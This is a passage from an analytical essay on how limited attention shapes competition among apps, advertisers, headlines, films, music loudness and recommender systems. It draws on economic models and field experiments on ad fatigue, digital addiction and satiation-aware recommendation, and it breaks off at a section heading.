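Suppose ten equally gripping apps share five hours of a person's day, and the person divides the time in proportion to how gripping each app is, so each gets 30 minutes. If one becomes 10% more gripping, its time rises to 32.7 minutes and each of the others falls to 29.7. If the day had no limit and each app's time rose in proportion to its appeal, the same improvement would have brought it 33 minutes without taking time from the others. The limit removes only about a tenth of the time an app gains by becoming more gripping, and it gives the other nine companies a reason to respond. Once they have all caught up, each app is back at 30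 minutes, but all ten are more gripping than before.

An app gains most from escalation when it has many rivals, and cheap AI-made content increases their number. If only two apps shared the five hours, the limit would remove about half of the reward, because an app that already holds half the time has less left to take.

### More messages than anyone can read

Anderson and de Palma (2012), in *Competition for attention in the Information (overload) Age*, modelled advertisers who compete for limited attention. Each person reads only some of the ads they receive. Firms in the same sector compete on price, so a person buys the cheapest of that sector's offers they read, while ads from all sectors compete to be read. Firms keep sending ads until another would not pay for itself.

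A simplified version with equally profitable sectors shows how this works. If a person reads a ads out of the N that arrive, each ad has a chance of a/N of being read. The firm with the highest price in its sector makes a sale only if the other a − 1 ads that the person reads all come from different sectors. With S sectors, the probability of that is (1 − 1/S)ᵃ⁻¹. Cheaper ads sell more often but earn less per sale, so in equilibrium every ad earns the same on average. If a sale at the highest price is worth π and an ad costs k to send, firms stop adding ads when

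π · (a/N) · (1 − 1/S)ᵃ⁻¹ = k

which gives N = a · (π/k) · (1 − 1/S)ᵃ⁻¹. The table assumes 20 sectors and a sale worth 50 times the cost of an ad.

| Ads a person reads | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ads sent to that person | 204 | 315 | 377 | 271 |
| Ads sent for each one read | 41 | 32 | 19 | 7 |

Anderson and de Palma call this rise and fall in advertising the "information hump". Advertising to people who read very little is hardly worthwhile. People who read a lot compare several offers from the same sector, which lowers prices and makes advertising less profitable. As attention gets scarcer, firms send more ads for each one people read.

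For someone who reads ten ads, the total rises from 67 with five sectors to 315 with 20 and 457 with 100, but it can never pass 500. That limit depends on what a sale is worth and what an ad costs. Halving the cost of an ad doubles the limit, even though people read no more ads than before. Anderson and de Palma conclude that there is too much advertising overall, because each sender ignores how its ad makes everyone else's less likely to be read.

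Ads in this model differ only in number and price, so no firm can make its ad more striking. The model can explain why a fixed amount of attention attracts a growing volume of messages, but historical evidence is needed to tell whether the messages also get stronger.

### Topics that rise and fall faster

Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, analysed about 43 billion tweets and listed the 50 most used hashtags for every hour from 2013 to 2016. The number of different hashtags on the list rose from 25,031 in 2013 to 36,703 in 2016, while the average time each spent there fell from 17.5 hours to 11.9. A typical hashtag's peak use hardly changed, but hashtags reached their peak faster and faded faster.

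They found similar acceleration in cinema takings over four decades, the use of phrases in books over a century, Google searches and Reddit comments. Visits to Wikipedia pages and citations of scientific papers barely sped up, perhaps because popularity matters less when people are looking for knowledge.

They explain this with a model in which a topic grows because people imitate each other, slows as they get bored with what others have already posted, and gives way to newer topics. In the model, a topic on its own peaks at K·p/2c, where p is the rate at which people produce posts, c is the rate at which they consume them, and K sets how much attention the topic can absorb. It gets 2K/c attention in total. If people both post and read twice as fast, the peak stays the same, but the topic ends in half the time and gets half the total attention.

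Changing only this speed in the full model, which has many competing topics, reproduced the other changes in the Twitter data. That is impressive, but Twitter's design and users also changed in those years and could have caused some of these effects. People can consume faster in the same number of hours by reading shorter items or using two screens at once.

The average album's stay in the American and German charts also fell, from about 13 weeks in 1990 to about five in 2014–15, according to *Five decades of US, UK, German and Dutch music charts*. The paper reports that streaming reduced the number of different albums in the charts, which means longer stays, so turnover can slow again.

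### Headlines that hold something back

Websites can count the clicks on each headline, whereas newspapers could not tell which headline sold a copy. *The evolution of online news headlines* (Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen, 2025) tracked about 40 million headlines from English-language outlets over two decades. Headlines became longer and more negative, and more of them used a clickbait style. According to a press release on the German science news service idw, this happened at outlets of every quality, and competition is one possible cause, along with falling production costs and a general change in style.

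Experiments give a better idea of what the competition rewards. The American publisher Upworthy tested several headlines for each story by showing them to different visitors at random. An early success, with 17 million views, was a video whose original title gave only the speaker's name, Zach Wahls, and the subject, family. Upworthy renamed it "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got". In *When curiosity gaps backfire*, Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025) analysed 8,977 of these tests from 2013 to 2015 and scored each headline from 0 to 5 for how concrete its words were. The word "tomato" scores 5 and "idea" scores 1.62.

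Headlines that were neither very vague nor very concrete did best. In tests where all the headlines were very vague, the analysis predicts that more concrete wording would raise the share of people who clicked from 0.86% to 0.91%. In tests where they were all very concrete, it predicts that vaguer wording would raise the share from 1.06% to 1.17%. This fits earlier experiments in which people were most curious about a trivia answer when they were about half sure of it.

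Headlines can become too vague to attract readers, but Upworthy's had mostly not reached that point. The headlines were so vague that more detail would have helped in only 8.7% of the tests, and so concrete that less detail would have helped in 50.9%. Upworthy was already famous for clickbait, although its readers may have liked vague headlines more than most people do.

Aubin Le Quéré and Matias write that publishers widely used these headlines until Facebook changed its algorithm to show them to fewer people. The change does not seem to have reversed the longer trend that Nickl and colleagues found.

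Wording that attracts the most clicks can also leave readers worse informed. In an experiment described in UC San Diego's *Missing Information Can Misinform*, freelance writers produced nearly 600 summaries of scientific research. The attention-grabbing summaries were no less accurate than the others, but they left out more, especially about the research methods.

### How short can a shot get?

Films also sped up for decades. *Quicker, Faster, Darker* (Cutting, Brunick and colleagues, 2011) measured 160 English-language films released between 1935 and 2010 and found that shots became shorter and contained more movement. The average shot lasted about ten seconds in 1950 and about four in 2010, according to *Temporal fractals in movies and mind*.

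The psychologist James Cutting thinks that as viewers became better at following films, film-makers could ask more of them, and viewers learned in turn from the faster films (Bordwell, 2022, *Movies by the numbers*, a review of Cutting's book). Students who watched old films for Cutting mostly enjoyed them, but some complained that they were slow. Cutting attributes this to quicker visual skills, not shrinking attention spans.

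Salt (2022), in *The End of the Great Speed-Up*, found that average shot length in films stopped falling around 2000. *Temporal fractals in movies and mind* describes a roughly linear decline until 2010, so the date is uncertain, though a straight line through sixty years of data can miss a flat final decade.

The need to follow a story is a likelier explanation than the limits of eyesight for why shots stopped getting shorter. Four seconds leaves time for several glances, but nearly two-thirds of the shots in Cutting's films show conversations, and it is hard to cut a shot of someone talking much shorter than a remark. The limit would then come from the audience, but nobody seems to have tested this directly.

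Salt reports that since about 2000 film-makers have turned to other ways of setting their films apart, making more use of movement within the frame, saturated colour and fast talk. *Big Words, Bad Shots, No Breaths* (Follows, 2026) reports that gunfire in action films is up 43% since 2000. It also analyses the dialogue of 70,985 films. The most intense moments have not become more intense, and the peak year was 1991. But the share of running time with high-intensity dialogue has risen by 21% since 1940, and a measure of how far a film calms down in the middle has fallen by about 35%.

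Follows links this to competition from phones. The actor Matt Damon said Netflix had asked for a big action scene in the first five minutes of a film, and for characters to repeat the plot three or four times, because viewers are on their phones. Yet competition for viewers' time has not made films shorter. The share of widely released films running over two hours rose from 14% in the 1980s to 32% in the 2020s.

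### The loudness war

A digital recording has a maximum level, which engineers call 0 decibels full scale (dBFS), and quieter levels have negative values. An engineer who wants a louder song can't raise its highest peaks past that maximum, but can reduce the peaks and turn up the rest. The song then sounds louder than competing songs at the same volume setting, but there is less contrast between a drum hit and the sound around it.

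Serrà, Corral and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring the Evolution of Contemporary Western Popular Music*, analysed 464,411 recordings from 1955 to 2010. Median loudness rose from −22 to −13 dBFS, about an eightfold increase in power. Deruty and Pachet (2015), in *The MIR Perspective on the Evolution of Dynamics in Mainstream Music*, analysed 7,200 well-reviewed tracks and found that the loudness race accelerated around 1990, peaked in 2007 and then eased. They projected that most measures would return to their earlier levels between 2017 and 2026. That may have been optimistic, since in *Recording artist career comparison through audio content analysis*, which compares rock acts, the recordings' energy never really returned to its pre-1994 level.

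The usual explanation for the end of the loudness race is a rule change. According to Spotify's *Track not as loud as others?*, the service adjusts every track to −14 LUFS (a unit of average perceived loudness). It turns down a track mastered at −6 LUFS by 8 decibels, so the loud master gains nothing, and a more dynamic track may seem punchier. Spotify's target was −11 LUFS until July 2017, according to MeterPlugs' *Spotify Lowers Normalization Level* (2017).

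Loudness peaked in 2007, a year before Spotify launched, so streaming doesn't fully explain the decline. Apple's iTunes already had an optional setting that evened out volume, and engineers were campaigning against loud masters. Listeners were complaining too. Deruty and Pachet cite a 2008 newspaper article about heavy-metal fans who found new records too loud. Listeners and engineers probably reversed the trend, and streaming services then removed most of the remaining reward for loudness.

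Volume adjustment on streaming services has not entirely ended the competition to be loud. *Exploring trends in audio mixes and masters* (Mourgela, Quinton and colleagues, 2024) examined 150,217 finished tracks that mostly amateur producers had uploaded to a checking tool. The tracks clustered around −14 LUFS, but 79% were louder than that. *8 Bits to End the Loudness War* (2026) points out that apps and devices often bypass volume adjustment or let people switch it off. Pro Tools Expert's *Why the loudness war still isn't over* estimates that about one listener in five still hears tracks at their original level. It also reports that quieter songs do just as well on services that don't adjust volume. If so, producers spent years competing over something that most listeners hardly cared about.

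Whether this could happen again depends partly on who changes the rules. Spotify earns nothing when one song drowns out another, and matching loudness across items spares listeners annoyance, according to the Audio Engineering Society's guide *Loudness Normalization*. A video platform has no such reason to restrain clips that hold people longer, because it earns money from the extra viewing time.

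### New items, similar sounds

Faster turnover may not bring more variety, as the example of music suggests. Serrà and colleagues also measured timbre, the colour of a sound, which depends on instruments and recording methods. Since 1965 the most common timbres have taken a growing share of the total. But the ranking of timbres kept changing, with an average correlation between years of only 0.57, compared with 0.97 for combinations of notes. Listeners would have noticed the new sounds but could easily have missed the narrowing range.

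Rivals also tend to copy the same features at the same time. Deruty and Pachet found that a track's year of release predicts its loudness better than its genre does. The news outlets in the headline study also changed in similar ways, whatever their quality. Full hours can't be the only cause, because the range of timbres began to narrow while Americans' free time was still growing.

A cap on hours therefore seems to speed up turnover without guaranteeing variety. It does little to limit intensity. When audiences objected or a platform changed its rules, intensity stopped rising in one feature but often kept rising in another. Sameness may be the more serious problem for producers. People tire of a whole stream when its items start to feel alike, and this happens sooner when competition pushes every producer towards the same winning features.

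## Do consumers learn to resist?

The last proposed limit is that consumers learn from experience. Unlike habituation, which can weaken a response without the person understanding why, learning requires people to connect a product with its drawbacks and then act on that. Someone who has regretted clicking on a hundred teasing headlines may ignore the next one, however well the publisher has written it.

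The clearest measurements come from online advertising, where a firm can randomly vary how many adverts millions of people see and observe how they respond.

### How Google measured learning

People who see more adverts click on a smaller share of them, but this doesn't prove that they have learned anything. The extra adverts may be less relevant, which would lower the click rate from the first day. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google separated learning from relevance. Google gave one group of users a different set of adverts for months while a control group saw the usual ones, then showed both groups the same adverts. Any remaining difference in click rates had to come from what the groups had seen before.

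This method gives a result only after the experiment ends, so Google added another group. Each day it showed the new adverts to a fresh random set of users, for that day only. Suppose the control group clicks on 10% of adverts, the one-day users on 8.5% and the long-exposed users on 8%. The immediate effect of the new adverts is then 1.5 percentage points, and the learned effect is the remaining 0.5 points.

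Google used this design on ten changes to the number and ranking of its search adverts. In each case people's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, and the change slowed over time. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report that people became less likely to click after seeing irrelevant adverts or clicking through to poor pages, and more likely to click after seeing good ones. They call these learned responses ads blindness and ads sightedness.

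The learned effects were often much smaller than the immediate ones, but they were strong on smartphones, and Google cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. In one of the launches that made up this cut, the click rate rose by nearly a fifth among the users who had the new version longest, though part of the rise was due to an immediate gain in quality. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the reduction benefited both users and the business.

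This case fits the sceptic's argument, since Google pushed adverts too hard, its users learned to ignore them, and it cut back. But Google could measure the damage and bore most of it, because the same people would be back on its results page the next day. A small website that shares its visitors with thousands of others bears only a small part of the damage when it teaches them to ignore adverts.

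One of the first banner adverts, which AT&T ran on the website HotWired in 1994, reportedly drew clicks from 44% of the people who saw it. Typical rates today are a small fraction of 1%. Some of this fall happened because the early audience was small and curious, and because many banners now appear where hardly anyone looks. But people also learned to ignore anything on a page that resembled a banner, and *Text Advertising Blindness* examines whether people also ignore adverts made only of text.

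*Investigating the influence of ads on user search performance, behaviour, and experience* (2021) notes that, in eye-tracking studies, people's eyes still rest on adverts they ignore, so ignoring an advert doesn't mean avoiding the sight of it.

### Twenty-one months of Pandora

People may leave if adverts are annoying enough. *Empirical Evaluation Of Cost Of Annoying Ads*, which used three natural experiments covering 10 million users, found that people avoided Yahoo's front page after seeing intrusive adverts there. The best evidence on how long this takes comes from Pandora, an American internet radio service that plays adverts between songs. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on almost 35 million Pandora listeners from June 2014 to April 2016. Pandora varied the number of breaks per hour and the number of adverts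 in each break, and kept each listener on one schedule throughout.

Each extra advert per hour reduced listening by about 2.1% in the final month. The table shows four of the groups, with the usual schedule set to 100. The bottom row is the product of the first two, so it is approximate.

| Adverts per hour | 2.7 | 3.6 (usual) | 4.3 | 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listening time in the final month | 102 | 100 | 98 | 97 |
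| Total adverts heard | 77 | 100 | 115 | 134 |

Pandora's listeners did learn to resist adverts, but only weakly. The group with the most adverts listened 3% less than usual and still heard about a third more adverts in total. If Pandora could have sold all the extra advertising time, listeners' resistance would have reduced the gain by only about a tenth. More adverts also led more people to pay for the version without them, so Pandora earned money even from people who were tired of the adverts.

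Learning was also slow. In the early months, a 1% increase in adverts reduced listening by about 0.02%. This effect grew to about 0.07% and took 12 to 15 months to level off. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, on a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users, also found that listening took over a year to settle. Most companies test a change for days or weeks. A company that did so here would have seen about a third of the eventual drop in listening, and might have run more adverts than was good even for its profits.

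Most of the lost listening came from people who returned on fewer days or stopped coming back. Only about 18% came from people listening for less time on the days they tuned in. At least in this case, what people had learned affected whether they started listening much more than how long they listened.

*Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) found a weaker effect. The experiment used a design like Google's, varying the minimum gap between adverts from three posts to nine. After three months the learned effects were much smaller than the immediate ones, though most had not yet levelled off. Daily visitors quickly settled into a stable pattern. Infrequent visitors kept changing their behaviour, which probably explains a gradual change in how many people interacted with the feed. The total number of interactions, which comes mostly from frequent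 visitors, showed no further change. If this is typical, learning over months mostly changes what light users do, but the sceptic's argument depends most on it changing what the heaviest users do.

### Can learning keep up?

Slow learning is a problem when the product keeps changing. Suppose that resistance to a new tactic builds along a curve like those in Google's data, and is 95% complete after a year, roughly as at Pandora. If a producer switches to a fresh tactic every T months and people have to start learning again each time, their average resistance, as a share of its full strength, is

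1 − (4/T)(1 − e^(−T/4))

| Months between new tactics | 24 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average resistance, as a share of its full strength | 83% | 68% | 48% | 30% | 12% |

A producer who changes tactics every month would meet only an eighth of the resistance that people are capable of.

The calculation is too pessimistic if learning to resist one tactic helps consumers resist the next, and sometimes it does. People who have learned to ignore banners ignore new ones on sight, and shoppers resisted the pressure to buy before stocks ran out even in AI-made adverts they had never seen. Producers can best respond with a tactic that doesn't resemble the old one. LinkedIn's adverts, for example, appear as posts in the same feed as updates from people's contacts.

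### Habits that people might foresee

People find it harder to resist things they enjoy than adverts, which are a nuisance they put up with to get something else. Some economists doubt that consumers have anything to learn. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) argue that even heroin users are usually following a consistent plan to get the most from their lives as a whole, and they apply the theory to music and television as well as drugs.

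Their model keeps track of past use as a stock, S, which changes according to

dS/dt = c − δS − h(D)

Here c is current consumption, δ is the rate at which the effects of past use fade, and h(D) is the effect of money spent on changing the stock, such as the fee for a smoking clinic. In a harmful addiction, a larger stock makes any given amount of consumption less satisfying and makes the next unit more attractive than it would otherwise be. Becker and Murphy call a good potentially addictive for someone if consuming more of it now leads that person to consume more later.

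The outcome depends on how strongly the stock raises consumption. Suppose a fifth of the stock fades each day, and a person watches videos for 30 minutes a day plus k minutes for each unit of stock. Use stops rising when new consumption replaces what fades, at 30 × 0.2/(0.2 − k) minutes a day.

| Strength of the habit, k | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.20 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily use once it settles | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 5 hours | never settles |

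Two people who start with the same taste for videos can end up watching very different amounts because the habit takes hold more strongly in one of them. In a fuller version of the model, a person can also have a tipping point, below which use falls to zero and above which it climbs to a high level. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why most people either smoke a good deal or don't smoke at all, and why a stressful few months can leave someone with a lasting addiction.

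In this theory, heavy users have weighed the later costs and accepted them, perhaps because they care much more about the present than the future. If the theory is right, they do not consume too much by their own standards, and learning will not reduce their consumption because they already know what they are doing. Becker and Murphy accept that addicts are often unhappy, but say they would be even unhappier without the drug. They compare smokers who say they want to quit with single people who say they want to marry.

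Orphanides and Zervos (1995), in *Rational Addiction with Learning and Regret*, still assume that people plan carefully, but not that they know how a product will affect them. Some people are prone to addiction and others are not, and they can find out only by consuming. Suppose that a product gives everyone 10 units of pleasure and later causes 60 units of harm to those who are prone. Someone who estimates their own risk at one in ten expects 6 units of harm and tries it, while someone who estimates one in five expects 12 and stays away. If a thousand people estimate their risk at one in ten and are right, all of them try the product and about a hundred come to regret it.

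In this model, people learn whether they are prone to addiction by consuming, but consuming also builds the habit. The people most at risk are those who are prone to addiction and confident that it won't happen to them. The theory doesn't predict how common they are. If a product hooks people quickly, they have less time to discover that they are prone, and if its early use is pleasant for everybody, they learn little until the habit has formed.

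### Paying people to use their phones less

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, tested several of these ideas on about 2,000 American adults in 2020. Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use during one three-week period. In a second random assignment, they let some participants set daily time limits that, in most cases, couldn't be overridden immediately.

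The payments reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after they ended, the paid group still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. Using the apps less for a while therefore reduces later use, which makes them habit-forming in Becker and Murphy's sense.

The researchers also told people about the payments three weeks before the payments began. Someone who plans ahead as Becker and Murphy describe would have started cutting back at once, since a weaker habit makes it easier to earn the money later. Participants cut back only slightly, if at all, and their response was about 12% of what the theory predicts. Yet when asked to predict their use after the payments ended, they accounted for the lasting effect quite accurately. They understood that the habit would persist, but took little or no account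 of this when deciding how much to use their phones that day.

The time limits are harder still to reconcile with a consistent plan, because a person who always sticks to their plan has no use for a lock on their own phone. Setting limits was optional, but 78% of those who could do so set limits that restricted them and kept using them to the end. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, and on average people would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. They had learned something about themselves and used it to restrict their later choices.

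Allcott and colleagues combined these results in a model and estimated that self-control problems, which habit makes worse, account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The average participant was spending about two and a half hours a day on the apps but, by this estimate, would have chosen about an hour and three-quarters in advance. The difference directly measures overshoot if the advance choice is the better guide to what is good for people. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, including that demand falls in a straight line as the cost rises, though most of the alternatives the researchers tried gave a larger effect. The participants had also chosen to join a study of phone use, and those who could set limits had help in choosing them.

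People's ignorance of their own habits explains little of their overuse. Control-group participants underestimated their use over the next three weeks by only about 6 minutes a day, or 4%, although they did so in every survey, even after a reminder of how much they had recently used the apps. Better information would have corrected this small error but left most of the overuse, which fits Kahneman's experience with errors of judgement.

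*Digital addiction*, a later policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), breaks down the average. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The brief also notes that short-video feeds have spread widely since 2020 and may be among the most engaging features on these platforms, so the figures may not describe phone use today.

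### Costs that are hard to notice

People learn most easily when a bad effect comes quickly, has an obvious cause and goes away when they change their own behaviour. A Pandora listener who hears a fifth advert in an hour is annoyed immediately, knows why, and can switch to another service. The effects of social media on well-being are much harder to trace.

The best measurements come from experiments that paid people to close their accounts for a while. In a 2020 study by Allcott and colleagues, four weeks without Facebook raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the population to just above the 53rd percentile. That is small, but still 25% to 40% of the effect of psychological interventions such as self-help and individual therapy. In a 2025 study, people who stayed off Facebook or Instagram for five weeks longer than a comparison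 group improved by about 0.05 standard deviations on a related index.

A single person would struggle to notice an effect of this size. Suppose someone compares their mood on days with and without an app, and their mood varies from day to day as much as well-being varies between people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.09 standard deviations with the usual statistical test, they would need about 1,900 days of each kind, or more than ten years in all. If the app hurt them ten times as much, they would need only about 20 days of each kind. Experience can therefore warn people whom a product harms badly, if the harm appears soon after use. It is nearly useless for detecting a small loss spread over a large population, and the experiments that did detect one needed many participants.

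Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems still cost American social media users about $20 billion a year in total, or roughly $80 each. They also point out that people can value something they overuse. Estimates of what individual platforms are worth to Americans, beyond what they pay, range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year.

### Knowing better and staying anyway

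A person may also fully understand the harm a product does and be unable to escape it alone. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and three colleagues asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. If other students kept their accounts, the average answer was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. Economists would usually conclude that the apps were worth about that much to them.

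The researchers then asked students how much they would pay, or need to be paid, for nearly everyone at their university, themselves included, to leave the app at the same time. On average, they would pay $28 for this to happen with TikTok and $10 with Instagram. The table combines the two sets of answers, setting the value of a month in which nobody uses the app at zero.

| Value of the month to an average student | TikTok | Instagram |
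|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the app | $0 | $0 |
| Everyone uses it, including the student | −$28 | −$10 |
| Everyone uses it except the student | −$87 | −$57 |

The sums are rough, because the two questions describe slightly different situations and an average hides the students who enjoy the apps. But the order of the rows explains why the students stayed. On average, they were better off on TikTok than off it alone, but would have been better off still if nobody used it, so a student who understood this perfectly would still keep the account. Individual learning cannot get everybody to leave at once, but laws and social norms can. In March 2026, a verdict in an American lawsuit held Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms.

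The same problem affects the deactivation experiments, which compare people who leave with people who stay while nearly all of the leavers' friends are still online. The small gain they find may combine a larger gain from using the app less with a loss from missing out. Allcott and colleagues also left such effects between users out of their 31% estimate. They note that if one person's use increases other people's, self-control problems will add more to a whole population's use than their model suggests.

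## Can an algorithm plan around boredom?

A recommender system, the software that chooses what a person sees next, can change the topic before the person gets bored enough to stop. If past viewing suggests that a third cooking video in a row would make someone put the phone down, the system can show a football clip and return to cooking later. People would still tire of any one thing, but their boredom would do little to shorten the session. Whether this works depends on how far boredom with one item spreads to others. It may or may not help the viewer, depending on what the platform is trying to maximise.

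### Taking turns

Computer scientists often treat recommendation as a multi-armed bandit, a problem named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and has to find the best one while playing. For a recommender, each item is a machine and the viewer's response is the payout. The classic version assumes a machine's average payout never changes. That can't be right for a song someone has just heard ten times, so Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, let an item's reward fall each time the system shows it and recover while the system shows other things.

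Each item has a satiation level s, which starts at zero. From one recommendation to the next, it becomes γ(s + 1) if the system has just shown the item, and γs if it has not, so γ is the share of satiation that carries over. Showing the item earns

b − λs

where b is the reward from a fresh item and λ is how strongly satiation reduces it. The full model also adds random noise to s.

In one of the paper's illustrations, b = 3, λ = 1.5 and γ = 0.8. The first showing of an item gives a reward of 3. An immediate repeat gives 1.8, because s has risen to 0.8, but a repeat after one other item gives 2.04, because s has dropped to 0.64. If the system has two such items, A and B, and four slots to fill, the order AABB gives a total of 9.6 and ABAB gives 10.08.

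Leqi and colleagues prove that when all items have the same b, λ and γ, the best plan is to show them in rotation. The system doesn't need to estimate how quickly people get bored, because it only has to pick the item it showed longest ago.

After a long rotation of K items, each item last appeared K steps ago, and before that 2K steps ago, 3K steps ago and so on. Those showings leave a satiation of γᴷ + γ²ᴷ + γ³ᴷ + …, which adds up to γᴷ/(1 − γᴷ). The reward from each recommendation therefore settles at

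b − λγᴷ/(1 − γᴷ)

| Items in rotation, K | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from each recommendation | −3.00 | 0.33 | 2.27 | 2.82 | 2.98 |

If showing nothing earns zero reward, repeating one item forever earns a negative reward, while having 20 items keeps the reward within 1% of what a completely new item would earn.

Boredom in this illustration halves about every three recommendations, but boredom with an overplayed song can last for weeks. If boredom with a clip halved every week and a person watched 240 clips a day, the platform would need about 11,000 clips, still a small library, to do as well as it does with 20 in the table.

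Real items differ in appeal, so a system that always shows whatever would please most at that moment can do worse than one that plans ahead. Suppose a favourite song gives a reward of 2.44 when fresh and another song gives 1, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.8. Over three slots, choosing the better song each time means playing the favourite at least twice in a row, for a total reward of 5.08. Playing the other song in the middle lets the favourite recover and raises the total to 5.24.

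Finding the best plan takes a lot of computation. Leqi and colleagues' computer took 27 minutes to find the best order for 30 recommendations drawn from five unequal items. Planning in blocks of up to 15 recommendations took less than two seconds and gave nearly as much reward. If the system has no estimate of how quickly people tire, their algorithm shows the viewer each item many times in a row to measure how fast the reward falls before it starts to plan.

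### When one clip tires people of another

In this model, boredom with one item has no effect on any other. Leqi and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since a diner who is sick of one restaurant's pizza will probably avoid pizza elsewhere too. In *Linear Bandits with Memory*, Clerici, Laforgue and Cesa-Bianchi (2023) describe each item by its features, and recent items reduce the reward from any item with the same features. Suppose rock and pop are separate features, a listener likes both equally, and the system has just played four pure rock songs. With one setting of the model, another rock song loses 80% of its reward, a pop-rock song loses 40%, and a pure pop song loses nothing. *Bellman-Centric Learning* (2026) extends this approach to cases where the order of the items matters.

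A small change to the rotation formula shows how much shared boredom could matter. Let a share q of satiation be common to all items, so that every recommendation adds to it. This part never gets a rest, so it settles at γ/(1 − γ), the level that a single endlessly repeated item would reach. The reward becomes

b − λ[(1 − q)γᴷ/(1 − γᴷ) + qγ/(1 − γ)]

| Items in rotation, K | 1 | 5 | 20 | Unlimited |
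|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared satiation (q = 0) | −3.00 | 2.27 | 2.98 | 3.00 |
| A quarter shared (q = 0.25) | −3.00 | 0.95 | 1.49 | 1.50 |
| Half shared (q = 0.5) | −3.00 | −0.37 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

When items share a quarter of their satiation, 20 items earn about half as much as they would if they were independent, and adding more hardly helps. When they share half, even an unlimited library earns no more than showing nothing. Sharing reduces the reward more when boredom lasts longer. If 90% of satiation carried over instead of 80%, a platform with independent items could compensate by roughly doubling its library. With a quarter shared, the reward would fall to about −0.4 however large the library was. Generative AI can make the library (K) as large as a platform likes, but this helps much only if the output is varied enough to keep the shared fraction (q) small.

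Nobody seems to have measured q for a real feed, but *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Leqi, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) gives some evidence on whether rotation works. Participants read the same 50 comics from five series and rated each comic on a nine-point scale. Forty people saw the series in rotation, and 38 saw ten comics from one series, then ten from the next. Rotation raised average enjoyment by 0.3 to 0.6 points for three of the series and made no clear difference for the other two.

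These averages combined opposite reactions. People who read comics less than daily enjoyed every series more in rotation, by 0.6 to 1.5 points, while daily readers enjoyed every series more in blocks, by 0.4 to 0.7 points. Each of these groups had only 16 to 23 people, so the split may not replicate. If it does, a platform would need less variety to keep its heaviest users than the rotation model suggests.

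Variety also has drawbacks, because unfamiliar items are often less appealing. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) argues that each person has a limit beyond which more unfamiliar content stops helping. Developers usually add novelty until average results get worse, and by then they may have passed many people's limits without noticing. A platform therefore can't remove shared boredom just by showing people random items.

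### Looking for fatigue in viewing records

Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, tried to find the point at which people tire of short videos. Their first dataset has about a million interactions by 10,000 volunteers on a real platform, all within one week, according to Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Content Depth Matters in Short-Video Recommendation*. The second comes from the Chinese app Kuaishou and covers 1,411 users and 3,327 videos over two months in 2020. Xu and colleagues started a new session whenever someone paused for more than an hour, and fitted the equation

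p = aC − ½bC² + wCT

Here p is the person's preference for the current video, C is how long they watch it, on a logarithmic scale, and T is a fading stock of earlier watching in the same session. The coefficient b is unrelated to the b in the bandit model. If w is positive, earlier watching makes the current video more attractive, which Xu and colleagues treat as a sign of addiction.

On average, w was positive in both datasets. Xu and colleagues interpreted the ratio a/b as the time after which fatigue sets in, and estimated it at 6.7 minutes in the first dataset and 4.9 in the second. They trained a language model, AddictSim, to imitate individual viewers. Training cut the model's error in predicting how much people watched in a session by about 70% in the first dataset and 38% in the second. The researchers used the model to test different orders of videos.

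They conclude that similar content is a main cause of fatigue, and suggest that platforms and regulators could use more varied recommendations to protect teenagers. They write that for adults, a platform could use the same tool to schedule videos and keep people coming back "without reaching the threshold of burnout".

The estimates in minutes are much less reliable than they look. The preference score p is the predicted chance of a click plus the share of the video that the person watched, so it doesn't measure enjoyment, and watching time appears on both sides of the equation. When w is positive, earlier watching can only raise p, so the downturn in the curve comes from the time spent on the current video rather than from tiredness that builds up over a session. The ratio a/b is a value of C, which is the logarithm of a number of seconds. A ratio of 6.7, taken literally, would mean watching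 one video for 58 days, so the figure in minutes must rest on a conversion that the paper doesn't explain. Xu and colleagues point out that an earlier study found a similar average of 5.63 minutes, but that study was about video lectures.

The simulation also fits poorly with the conclusion that similar content tires people. When the researchers reordered the videos to mix categories more evenly, the estimated peak fell from 6.7 minutes to about 2.3 and w became negative. If similarity caused fatigue, a more varied feed should have delayed it. But the reordering also favoured less popular videos, which may have been less appealing, and the viewers were simulated, so the study is weak evidence about what tires people. A platform that can experiment on its own users could measure this far better.

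### Suggesting a break

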